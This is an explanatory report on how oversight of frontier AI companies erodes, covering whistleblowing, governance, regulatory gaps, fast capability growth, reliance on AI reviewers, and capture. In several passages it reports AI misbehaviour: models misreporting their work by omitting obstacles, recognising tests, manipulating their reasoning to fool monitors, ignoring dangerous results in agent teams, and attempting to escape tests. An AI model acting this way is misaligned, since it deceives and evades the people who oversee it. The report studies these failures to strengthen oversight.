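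That autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the committee and two other oversight bodies, they write that they had followed the company's norms and were not the source of a leak to *The Information*. They argue that the abrupt dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, so the dismissals also removed someone who knew how to get outsiders the information they needed.

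The letter gives only one side of the dispute and does not establish why OpenAI dismissed them. It also reports that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for slower AI development, which is evidence that dissent had been possible. But staff who can no longer tell which conduct is allowed may stay silent, even if the company never meant to punish dissent.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

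Anthropic's trust is supposed to give people without a financial stake a say in how the company balances profit and the public interest. It has five seats, and existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four members in October 2026, including Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left it to become an Anthropic executive.

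The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), but the directors it elects could seek to do so.

Even that majority can lapse if a seat stays empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post from October 2026, describes a seven-seat board on which one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who could break a tie. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat. Until it did, the shareholder-elected directors could outvote the trust's, though directors don't necessarily vote in blocs.

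Critics have long doubted that the trust could defy shareholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on an effective altruism forum, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or end the trust under terms Anthropic had not published. Fried considers a similar power useful. He told Gioino that a large enough majority of investors could end the trust, which should keep trustees from provoking a crisis like OpenAI's. That power may make the trust more durable, but it also makes the trustees less likely to insist on a costly pause.

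The structure that Anthropic adopted for its stock market listing shifts power towards its seven founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they will together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The events at OpenAI in 2023 suggest that employees may well side with their leaders. The structure gives the company more protection from investors who want faster profits, but it leaves the trust less protected from management, since the founders include both the chief executive and the president, Daniela Amodei.

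The president also sits on the board committee that nominates directors, so she helps choose some of the people who oversee her. Stock exchange rules usually require this committee to be independent, but The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board.

Anthropic must brief the trustees regularly. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, which give it a source of information other than Anthropic's managers. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. However, they receive the report only after executives have approved it and then have 30 days to comment, so a decision may already have taken effect by the time they respond. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report.

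### Who may read the full Risk Report

In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed internal access to the reports. Instead of sharing the unredacted version with all staff who have regular security clearance, it must now share it with at least 200 employees, while the rest of the regular-clearance staff receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said that some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share as widely, especially as the company grows.

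It is reasonable to restrict who reads the full report, because a complete account of weak points in Anthropic's security would help anyone trying to steal a model. Two hundred readers are still far more than a board and a safety team. But Anthropic relies on employees to object if redactions make the public report misleading. Only employees who have seen the full version can do that reliably, and Anthropic's policy does not specify who chooses them. If most of the 200 work on safety or report to the same few executives, engineers elsewhere in the company might never see a fact whose importance only they would recognize.

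### Protection for people who speak up

In May 2024 *Vox* revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticizing the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologized, and OpenAI released former employees from the restriction. The agreements could have kept former employees from raising concerns publicly, even though they no longer depended on OpenAI for a salary.

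Anthropic promises not to use such agreements to stop anyone from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Staff can choose who receives an internal report, but if the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the safety policy, at least one recipient must be a director. In early 2026 the company also added a way to ask informally whether something might breach the policy, which could help an employee who has noticed something odd but isn't ready to accuse a colleague.

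Some employees also have legal protection that doesn't depend on company promises. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so a product engineer who finds a problem may have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law.

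SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not specifically protect a leak to a newspaper like the one in *AI 2027*. It also requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an employee can report a breach of the framework as a violation of the law. But if a company loosens its framework, its employees have fewer breaches to report.

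The European Union's whistleblower rules are broader. They cover contractors, job applicants and former workers, and protect people who go public if official channels fail or the danger is imminent. From August 2026, the rules also cover reports of AI Act violations. But they mostly help people who work in Europe, and most of the leading companies' researchers are in the United States.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would protect employees and contractors who report AI security flaws, violations of federal law or serious dangers to the public. They would be protected even if no specific rule forbids what the company is doing, which would matter for frontier AI because much of what safety staff worry about is legal. Companies could not make workers sign these rights away.

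### What a departure can prove

A resignation is stronger evidence of sincere concern when the person gives up a lot by leaving. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's agreement although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but sincere people can misjudge the risk. Specific claims, such as Leike's claim about computing power, are more useful because records or other witnesses could confirm them.

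Departures are weak evidence that a company's standards have fallen. AI researchers change jobs often, and rivals offer them a lot of money. Even those who leave in protest may not be accusing their employer of lowering its standards. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". As Raj reports it, the warning is about a danger across the industry, and someone could hold the same view of a company whose own safeguards were improving.

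Worried employees may stay at a company because they think they can do more good inside, because they need the salary, or because colleagues who objected have already gone, so a lack of resignations should not reassure outsiders. Outsiders could learn more by comparing how quickly safety staff and other researchers leave, and by checking whether the company replaces those who leave with people of similar experience and what happened to the warnings they gave before leaving.

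## How fixed rules and tests fall behind changing AI

A safety team can keep its staff and influence and still be enforcing a rule that no longer does much. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004) describes how American social programs came to protect people less, even though politicians had cut few of them. Far fewer low-paid workers had health coverage through their employers, for example, but public programs had not expanded to make up for it. Other scholars had concluded from the lack of cuts that the welfare state was largely intact, while Hacker looked at what the programs did for people. He used the term "drift" for changes in the effect of policies "without significant changes in those policies' structure".

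The US federal minimum wage is a simple case. It reached $7.25 an hour in 2009, and over the next 15 years inflation cut its value by almost a third, although Congress never voted to lower it.

Hacker accepts that some drift is accidental but argues that much of it is deliberate, because opponents who can't repeal a program block updates to it instead. An AI developer comfortable with an old rule could use the same tactic, since blocking an amendment is usually easier than repealing a law and attracts less attention. But AI changes so fast that a rule can become outdated before anyone proposes an update.

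### What the laws say about models used only inside a company

Product laws usually apply once a product reaches the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that AI laws have inherited this approach, although a model can be riskier inside the company that built it. Developers often use internal versions that comply with any request. They may also let a model edit the company's code or start training runs. An internal model can also change continuously, without the numbered releases that would prompt a new check.

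*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) does cover internal use. It defines catastrophic risk to include harm from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a developer must explain in its safety framework how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. METR's (2026) guide for AI companies' staff explains that large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal-use assessments every three months, or on another agreed schedule. If OpenBrain, the company in *AI 2027*, were subject to this law, its summaries would have to cover Agent-3, the model that British testers never saw.

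The law still leaves a lot to developers. They are supposed to review their safeguards before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper point out that the law doesn't define that word. Developers must publish a report on a model only when they make it available to outsiders. State officials receive summaries without the underlying test results and have no independent way to verify the summaries.

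New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and requires them to register. The state learns from registration which companies to ask, but not which models they are running internally.

The European Union's AI Act is unclear about whether it covers models that companies use only internally. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", which seems to include internal deployment. But its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A developer could argue that a model helping to build its successor is still doing research. Kwon and Casper interpret the Act's main research exemption as covering only systems made and used solely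 for scientific research, but they consider the boundaries untested.

| Law | Does it cover internal use? | When must the developer reassess or report? | What do officials receive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, but "extensively" has no definition | Summaries every three months, framework review every year | Risk summaries without the underlying data |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined term | Same as California | Same as California, plus a register of developers |
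| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, though research exemptions leave room for dispute | When abilities change "materially", as judged by the developer | The safety framework, and a detailed model report before a model goes on the market |

Legislators may have had good reason to choose a vague word like "extensively", since a precise figure, such as a number of users, could quickly become outdated. A regulator or court can extend a vague term to cover new uses, but until one does, the developer decides what the term covers.

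Other industries give officials earlier access. Kwon and Casper note that US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies submit trial plans and results before and during testing. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. METR describes these as procedural audits, which check whether a company followed its framework but not whether its models are safe. A company could therefore pass by following an outdated framework.

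### Thresholds set in computing power

These laws decide whom to cover partly by how much computation a developer used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic). The threshold is 10^26 operations in California, New York and Illinois, where most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25. Such a threshold has advantages because a developer can estimate the figure before training and has little room to dispute it afterwards.

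But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then in about two years developers could match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today with only a tenth as many, which is below California's threshold. Developers can also improve a model's results without adding to the training total by giving it better tools or letting it reason for longer before it answers.

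OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, for shared limits. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same in OpenAI's figures, although they came out almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason. California's threshold includes the computation used in later training, but the amount of computation doesn't measure how much ability that training added.

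The thresholds cover today's leading developers but are more likely to miss a smaller company that reaches the same dangerous ability later and more cheaply. The EU has a partial remedy, because its AI Office can extend the rules to a model below the threshold without new legislation, but the office has to notice the model first.

### How far AI can move between checks

METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how quickly a check becomes outdated. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. Models succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer. The researchers fitted a curve to the results to find each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model succeeds at it half the time.

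In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, and estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that trend holds, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) in *m* months:

| Time between checks | Growth in time horizon | A 27-hour horizon becomes | A check at this interval |
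|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours | California's internal-use summaries |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours | External evaluation of a developer's most capable models under the EU Code |
| 12 months | 10 times | 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks | California's framework review |
| 24 months | 100 times | 2,700 hours, or more than a working year | A law that legislators revisit every two years |

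At this pace, the horizon would nearly double in the three months Anthropic originally allowed between full tests, and more than triple in the six months it switched to in 2024.

These figures depend on the choice of tasks. METR (2026) reported that revising its task set in January 2026 lowered its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth over a year from about 10-fold to 17-fold. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the average from 2019 to 2025 lower, at a little less than two doublings a year, or slightly less than fourfold growth. Even at that rate, an annual check would be well out of date by the time of the next one.

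A model with a time horizon 100 times as long is not 100 times as dangerous, because danger also depends on what the model can access, how well its safeguards work and what it or its user is trying to do. Most of METR's tasks involve software, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A 50% success rate may be enough for a hacker who can keep trying, but not for a model that would have to escape notice every time.

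Horizons on real work also seem to be much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from similar data that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR's original tasks were unrealistic because a computer could score them, they did not involve working with anyone else, and mistakes rarely had consequences.

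These are good reasons not to read the 27-hour figure as a description of an AI employee, but OpenAI's data also show rapid change. In March its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they did better than that on tasks twice as long. Over those seven months, METR's trend would predict almost fourfold growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. Progress on real work may be slower than that and still be too fast for a yearly review.

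### Why capability tests are running out

A test stops being useful for tracking progress when the best models pass nearly all of it. METR expanded its task set in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger set as close to its ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the set had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long a person would take to do them. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached at least 16 hours, but only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

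Such wide ranges make forecasts hard to judge. In January Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by March she thought that was much too low. In November METR measured 27 hours, which is close to her original forecast, but it used a different and harder set of tasks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Harder tests are expensive. If the 10-fold annual growth continued, testing the limits of the best models a year from now would require tasks that take a person about 270 hours. Timing three experts on one such task would take roughly 20 weeks of paid work. By the time an evaluator had built a whole set, it might be too easy for the best models.

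METR has also begun to test work that a computer can't easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests are a better guide to whether AI can take over research, but they depend on human judges, who are slower than an automatic scorer and may disagree.

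Fixed tests can overstate ability too. In an experiment described in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. A developer that relied on the test score could therefore tighten its safeguards too early, which is safer than tightening them too late but still has significant drawbacks.

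Some evaluators have also had less time. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate its newest models, when they had previously had months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That is believable for tests a computer can run and score, but automation helps less when testers don't yet know what they are looking for. The EU Code now recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before a release.

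More time won't help much if a model behaves differently because it recognizes the test. METR's *Notes* also report a November 2026 study of 19 alignment tests, which examine how a model chooses to behave, and 36 capability tests, which examine what it can do. Recent models were increasingly good at telling the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this problem.

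As public tests become less informative, evaluators rely more on evidence from inside the companies. Anyone with the tasks and enough money can rerun a benchmark, but they can't rerun an assessment like METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the redacted evidence used in that assessment also had several plausible interpretations.

### Approval by similarity: the 510(k) route

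Medical devices offer a longer record of what can happen when regulators base new approvals on old ones. Under a US procedure called 510(k), a manufacturer can usually sell a device without new clinical trials if it shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. That older device may itself have been approved by comparison with an even older one.

Small differences can add up along such a chain, even if every manufacturer could truthfully say that its device closely resembled the one before. If some property were 5% higher in each new version of a device than in the last, the twentieth version would have more than two and a half times the original value.

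The ASR XL, a metal hip implant made by DePuy, came to market through 510(k), and US surgeons began implanting it in 2005. DePuy recalled it in August 2010, after British data showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the implant's ancestry through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. DePuy did not have to test the finished combination of parts in a clinical trial before selling it.

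Two studies published in *JAMA* in 2023 examined whether problems pass from one device to the next. Kushal Kadakia and colleagues started with 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had Class I recalls, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predecessors they could identify, 56 (44%) had relied on a predecessor with a Class I recall of its own. Compared with similar devices, those with a recalled predecessor were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later (95% confidence interval, 3.6 to 11.4). In the other study, Alexander Everhart and colleagues analyzed more than 35,000 devices and found that recalls were more common when a predecessor had an unresolved recall at the time of clearance.

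The studies show an association, which may arise partly because some kinds of device are riskier than others. A recall can also result from a manufacturing fault unrelated to the original design. Still, it is hard to defend a rule that lets a manufacturer cite a recalled device without showing that the new one has fixed the problem.

The route as a whole is easier to defend. Most new devices are modest improvements on old ones, and a full trial for each would delay useful products and might keep smaller manufacturers out of the market. Waiting for a better device can also harm patients. Ralph Hall, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, studied recalls from 2005 to 2009 and found that more than 99.5% of 510(k) submissions had not led to a Class I recall. A small risk can remain small even after a sixfold increase. When the Institute of Medicine recommended replacing the route in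 2011, it stressed that it was not calling the devices already on the market unsafe.

The EU's Code of Practice uses a similar shortcut for AI. A developer does not have to bring in external evaluators for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. This saves evaluators' time for the models that need it most. If the earlier model went through a full assessment, the new model is only one comparison removed from it, but if the earlier model also qualified by comparison, small differences can build up as they did with the hip implant.

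Small capability gains can add up quickly. On METR's trend, the time horizon of the best models grows about 1.5-fold in two months. A gain of that size could pass for a routine update, but six of them in a year would make the time horizon about 10 times as long.

The US Food and Drug Administration, which had authorized more than 1,250 AI-based devices by early 2025, according to Rost, has developed another way to handle products that keep changing. It lets manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes they expect to make and how they will test them, so the agency can judge the changes in advance. This works well for a program that reads X-rays and will need retraining on new images. A frontier developer would find such a plan much harder to write, because it often learns what a new model can do only after training it.

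## How reliance on AI weakens human review

Rules and tests fall behind partly because people can't write, run and judge them fast enough. AI companies therefore use AI for a growing share of that work, including checking other AI. This helps as long as people understand the AI's work well enough to step in when it goes wrong. If they stop checking, they may keep the formal power to overrule the AI but no longer know when to use that power.

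### Loss of control without a misaligned AI

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm inside the company by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend, because it was not good enough at hiding its actions or understanding its own situation. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument and looked for routes to severe harm that it had missed. One of these routes does not require the AI to have bad aims.

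Reliance on AI starts when engineers use it for low-risk jobs such as writing documentation and testing small pieces of code. The AI does these well, so the engineers give it more freedom and check its work less closely. Managers then give it tasks that senior engineers used to do, with less supervision over time. Eventually the AI writes most of the company's new software or runs much of its research, and the staff no longer understand the results well enough to notice a serious mistake. The reviewers call this "functional loss of control". Outsiders may find this form of erosion hard to see because the rule that a person must approve each change can stay in force throughout.

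The reviewers judged this route "highly plausible" unless a company has robust oversight. They gave a lower rating, low to moderate but rising, to the possibility that a misaligned model would deliberately weaken the company's safety tools so that a later model could get past them. Both ratings come from a six-person team that had little information about how DeepMind supervises its models. The team also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's natural bias toward finding it safe. The review therefore gives good reason to think that DeepMind's argument did not rule out this route, but it is not evidence that DeepMind's staff have stopped checking.

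### What happens to attention and skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions, or to assume nothing is wrong when it raises no warning, instead of checking. Deskilling is the loss of an ability that people no longer practice because a machine does the work. Automation bias can affect an expert on the first day with a good tool, but the expert can correct it by paying attention. Deskilling takes longer and can leave people unable to check the system's work even when they try.

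*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, found only one study that measured deskilling directly. In that study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

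The study did not assign patients at random, so the later group may have had fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time for doctors to lose a skill. The doctors were still using AI with other patients and may have become less watchful when it was off, which would be a problem of attention rather than skill.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped using it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but their results afterwards were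 not clearly different from those at the start.

The two studies measured different things, since not every polyp is an adenoma. AI also had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it. Based on both studies, deskilling in medicine is a real possibility but far from certain.

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues published a study in *Human Factors* in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Most of the pilots' ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand remained intact, even if they said they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, and recognizing that an instrument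 had failed. Reviewing an AI's work consists almost entirely of thinking tasks like these. The study didn't test the pilots before they began using automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots may keep these thinking skills better if they stay mentally engaged while the automation flies.

### How much AI companies have handed over

OpenAI reports that agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Watching a training run for faults is a kind of review, so the company can already give agents some of the work of noticing problems.

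The volume of work has grown even faster than the success rate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that each researcher's agents were doing the equivalent of 5.7 working days of work per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Even if researchers could check that work ten times as fast as the agents did it, checking all of it would take more than half of every working day. OpenAI warned that success rates may have risen partly because researchers changed which tasks they delegate. That could reflect good judgment about what agents can do, but it also means the rates don't measure ability alone.

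AI agents' work still needs checking. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that some of it looks finished but contains mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct. OpenAI's safety report on two models it released in November, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the models were more likely than an earlier model to omit known obstacles when describing their own work. A busy researcher who reads only the agent's summary will miss those obstacles.

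Staff may also talk to each other less. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some OpenAI teams stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents now do that work. This saves time, but experienced engineers used to hear about unusual faults in such sessions, and newer ones learned how to diagnose them.

Other evidence suggests that people still do much of the safety work at OpenAI. Documented contributions to safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, which the company attributed to hiring and to staff moving from other work. Safety monitoring researchers credited people with every idea they named behind the two latest Astra models. OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities and decide when to scale up or deploy a model. Whether those decisions remain meaningful depends on how much the people making them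 can learn without relying on the AI.

Anthropic plans to use AI for oversight on a much larger scale. Its safety policy sets the goal of an "eyes on everything" state. The company would keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behavior by employees or AI systems, and training that conflicts with the published constitution for its models. The plan is one of the measures for the automated-research threshold, which Anthropic said in November it had met.

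In the same part of the policy, Anthropic warns that AI may by then do much of the research behind risk assessments and may also be very good at deception. Its recommendations for the whole industry, which are not commitments, include holding analyses of threats from AI to very high standards of evidence and considering carefully whether AI has manipulated much of the key evidence.

### When AI agents leave safety to each other

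A company that uses many AI agents might expect them to catch one another's mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents is as careful as a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

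No program could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and meet the cost target. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, which put the average cost at $1,445 or more, above the target. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and savings. The researchers compared the choices of a lone agent with those of a team in which a manager divided the work among eight coders.

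With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the lone agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave by testing a single agent, or even by testing a team on another task.

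Much of the gap in the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. Agents in teams ran the complete program on real data less often, so they found fewer dangerous results. When they found one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Across the models, lone agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. Those three behaviors explained less of the gap in the news task.

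Most of the obvious remedies were unreliable, including having agents review each other's work, giving the reviewers explicit safety instructions, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Group chats helped with some models but not consistently. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. Even this only partly closed the gap for one model in the news task.

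All five models were Claude models, so other companies' agents may behave differently. Still, the results are a reason not to measure oversight by the number of AI reviewers, because eight agents that each check their own part can let through a danger that one agent responsible for the whole would have caught.

### The case for AI reviewers

The strongest argument for AI review is that most of the work would otherwise get no review. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic had to go through 141,006 of its own test runs. At five minutes each, that would take one person almost six working years. Companies won't hire enough reviewers to read everything their agents do, so if only people were allowed to review, nobody would look at most of it.

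Reading a sample is a good way to find common faults. If a fault affects 1% of records, someone who reads 300 at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. But if an agent tries to escape its test environment once in 100,000 runs, someone who reads the records of 300 runs has only a 0.3% chance of seeing an attempt. AI reviewers can read every record, and that advantage is hard to replace when looking for rare but catastrophic events.

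Human reviewers also make mistakes. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues cite two disasters in each of which ordinary controls let through a single bad change. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. People sometimes trust machines too little, too. At Anthropic, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks.

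Some loss of skill may be worth accepting. Few people mind that calculators have made them worse at long division. However, people do not use calculators to decide whether to trust the next calculator, whereas they increasingly use AI to help test and monitor its successors.

These arguments justify using AI reviewers widely, but not letting people stop reviewing. Suppose a person misses 20% of problems and an AI reviewer misses 10%. If both check everything and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only 2%. If the person looks only at what the AI flags, the total missed will be at least 10%, because the person never sees what the AI misses. If the person rarely dismisses a correct warning, the total will still be lower than the 20% they would miss alone, so the company may reasonably think its oversight has improved. But if the person dismisses a fifth of the correct warnings,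 the total rises to 28%, which is worse than having no AI reviewer.

Now suppose a new model is better at hiding problems, and the AI reviewer starts to miss half of them. If a person still checks independently, the overall miss rate rises to 10%. The person also keeps finding problems the AI missed, which reveals that the AI reviewer has become worse. If people see only the flagged cases, they will notice fewer warnings and could easily take that for good news.

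### When AI review adds to human oversight

AI review adds to human oversight when people can find out what the AI misses. They can do this by judging a random sample of the cases it has passed, preferably before they see its verdict. Random samples rarely contain the rarest dangers, so people also need to plant known problems and count how many the AI catches. In summer 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for ways around its monitoring of internal agents and found several new weaknesses, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but METR has not verified this.

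An AI reviewer's mistakes also need to differ from those of the AI it reviews. Two copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots, while a much older model, like the outdated monitors in *AI 2027*, may not understand what it is checking. Much current monitoring relies on reading models' written reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning (The AI Downside, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI 'An Alien Mind'*, 2026). Adding more AI reviewers won't fix this if they all read the same reasoning.

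People can check an AI reviewer much faster if it has to show its evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues used an AI model to read their agents' records, but told it to report a behavior only if it could quote the passage that showed it. A person can verify a quotation in seconds, but must either trust a bare score or work it out again from the start. Quotations don't show what the reviewer overlooked, so they can't replace the random samples.

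AI review replaces human oversight when people approve the AI's conclusions without the time, knowledge or authority to reach different ones. A company can guard against this by having staff regularly do some reviews without AI, though this is slower, and by making a particular person responsible for the safety of the whole system. It can also record how often staff overrule the AI. If they never do, the AI may always be right, or staff may have stopped checking carefully. The company can test this by planting errors and seeing whether staff catch them.

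## How overseers come to depend on the companies they oversee

Outside overseers could catch problems that a company's own reviewers, human or AI, miss. But these overseers often need things the company controls or influences, such as access to its models, people who understand them, and money or political support. Each of these needs can weaken oversight even if everyone involved is honest.

An evaluator without legal powers can examine a company's next model only if the company invites it back. Suppose it hopes to do ten more assessments, all equally valuable to the public, and publishing one harsh finding would raise the chance of losing all ten by 5 percentage points. Publishing would mean losing half an assessment on average (10 × 0.05). If the finding seems less valuable than that, the evaluator may leave it out and sincerely believe it is serving the public. But it will face the same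 choice next time, and the public may never learn of any of these findings.

Dependence on companies' expertise develops more slowly. Barkett and colleagues argue that people learn to evaluate frontier systems mainly by building them, so the knowledge accumulates at the companies that build them. An overseer that hires from the industry gets staff who know where to look for problems but may also share the industry's view of which risks are normal. The law professor James Kwak calls the influence of shared identity, status and friendships "cultural capture". An overseer that hires elsewhere may have to accept the company's tests because it can't design better ones.

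An overseer's funding can weaken its independence even if the company pays it nothing. A public agency gets its budget from politicians, and the industry lobbies them and employs their voters. If agency officials expect complaints from Congress after every strict decision, they may be strict only in the clearest cases.

### When influence becomes capture

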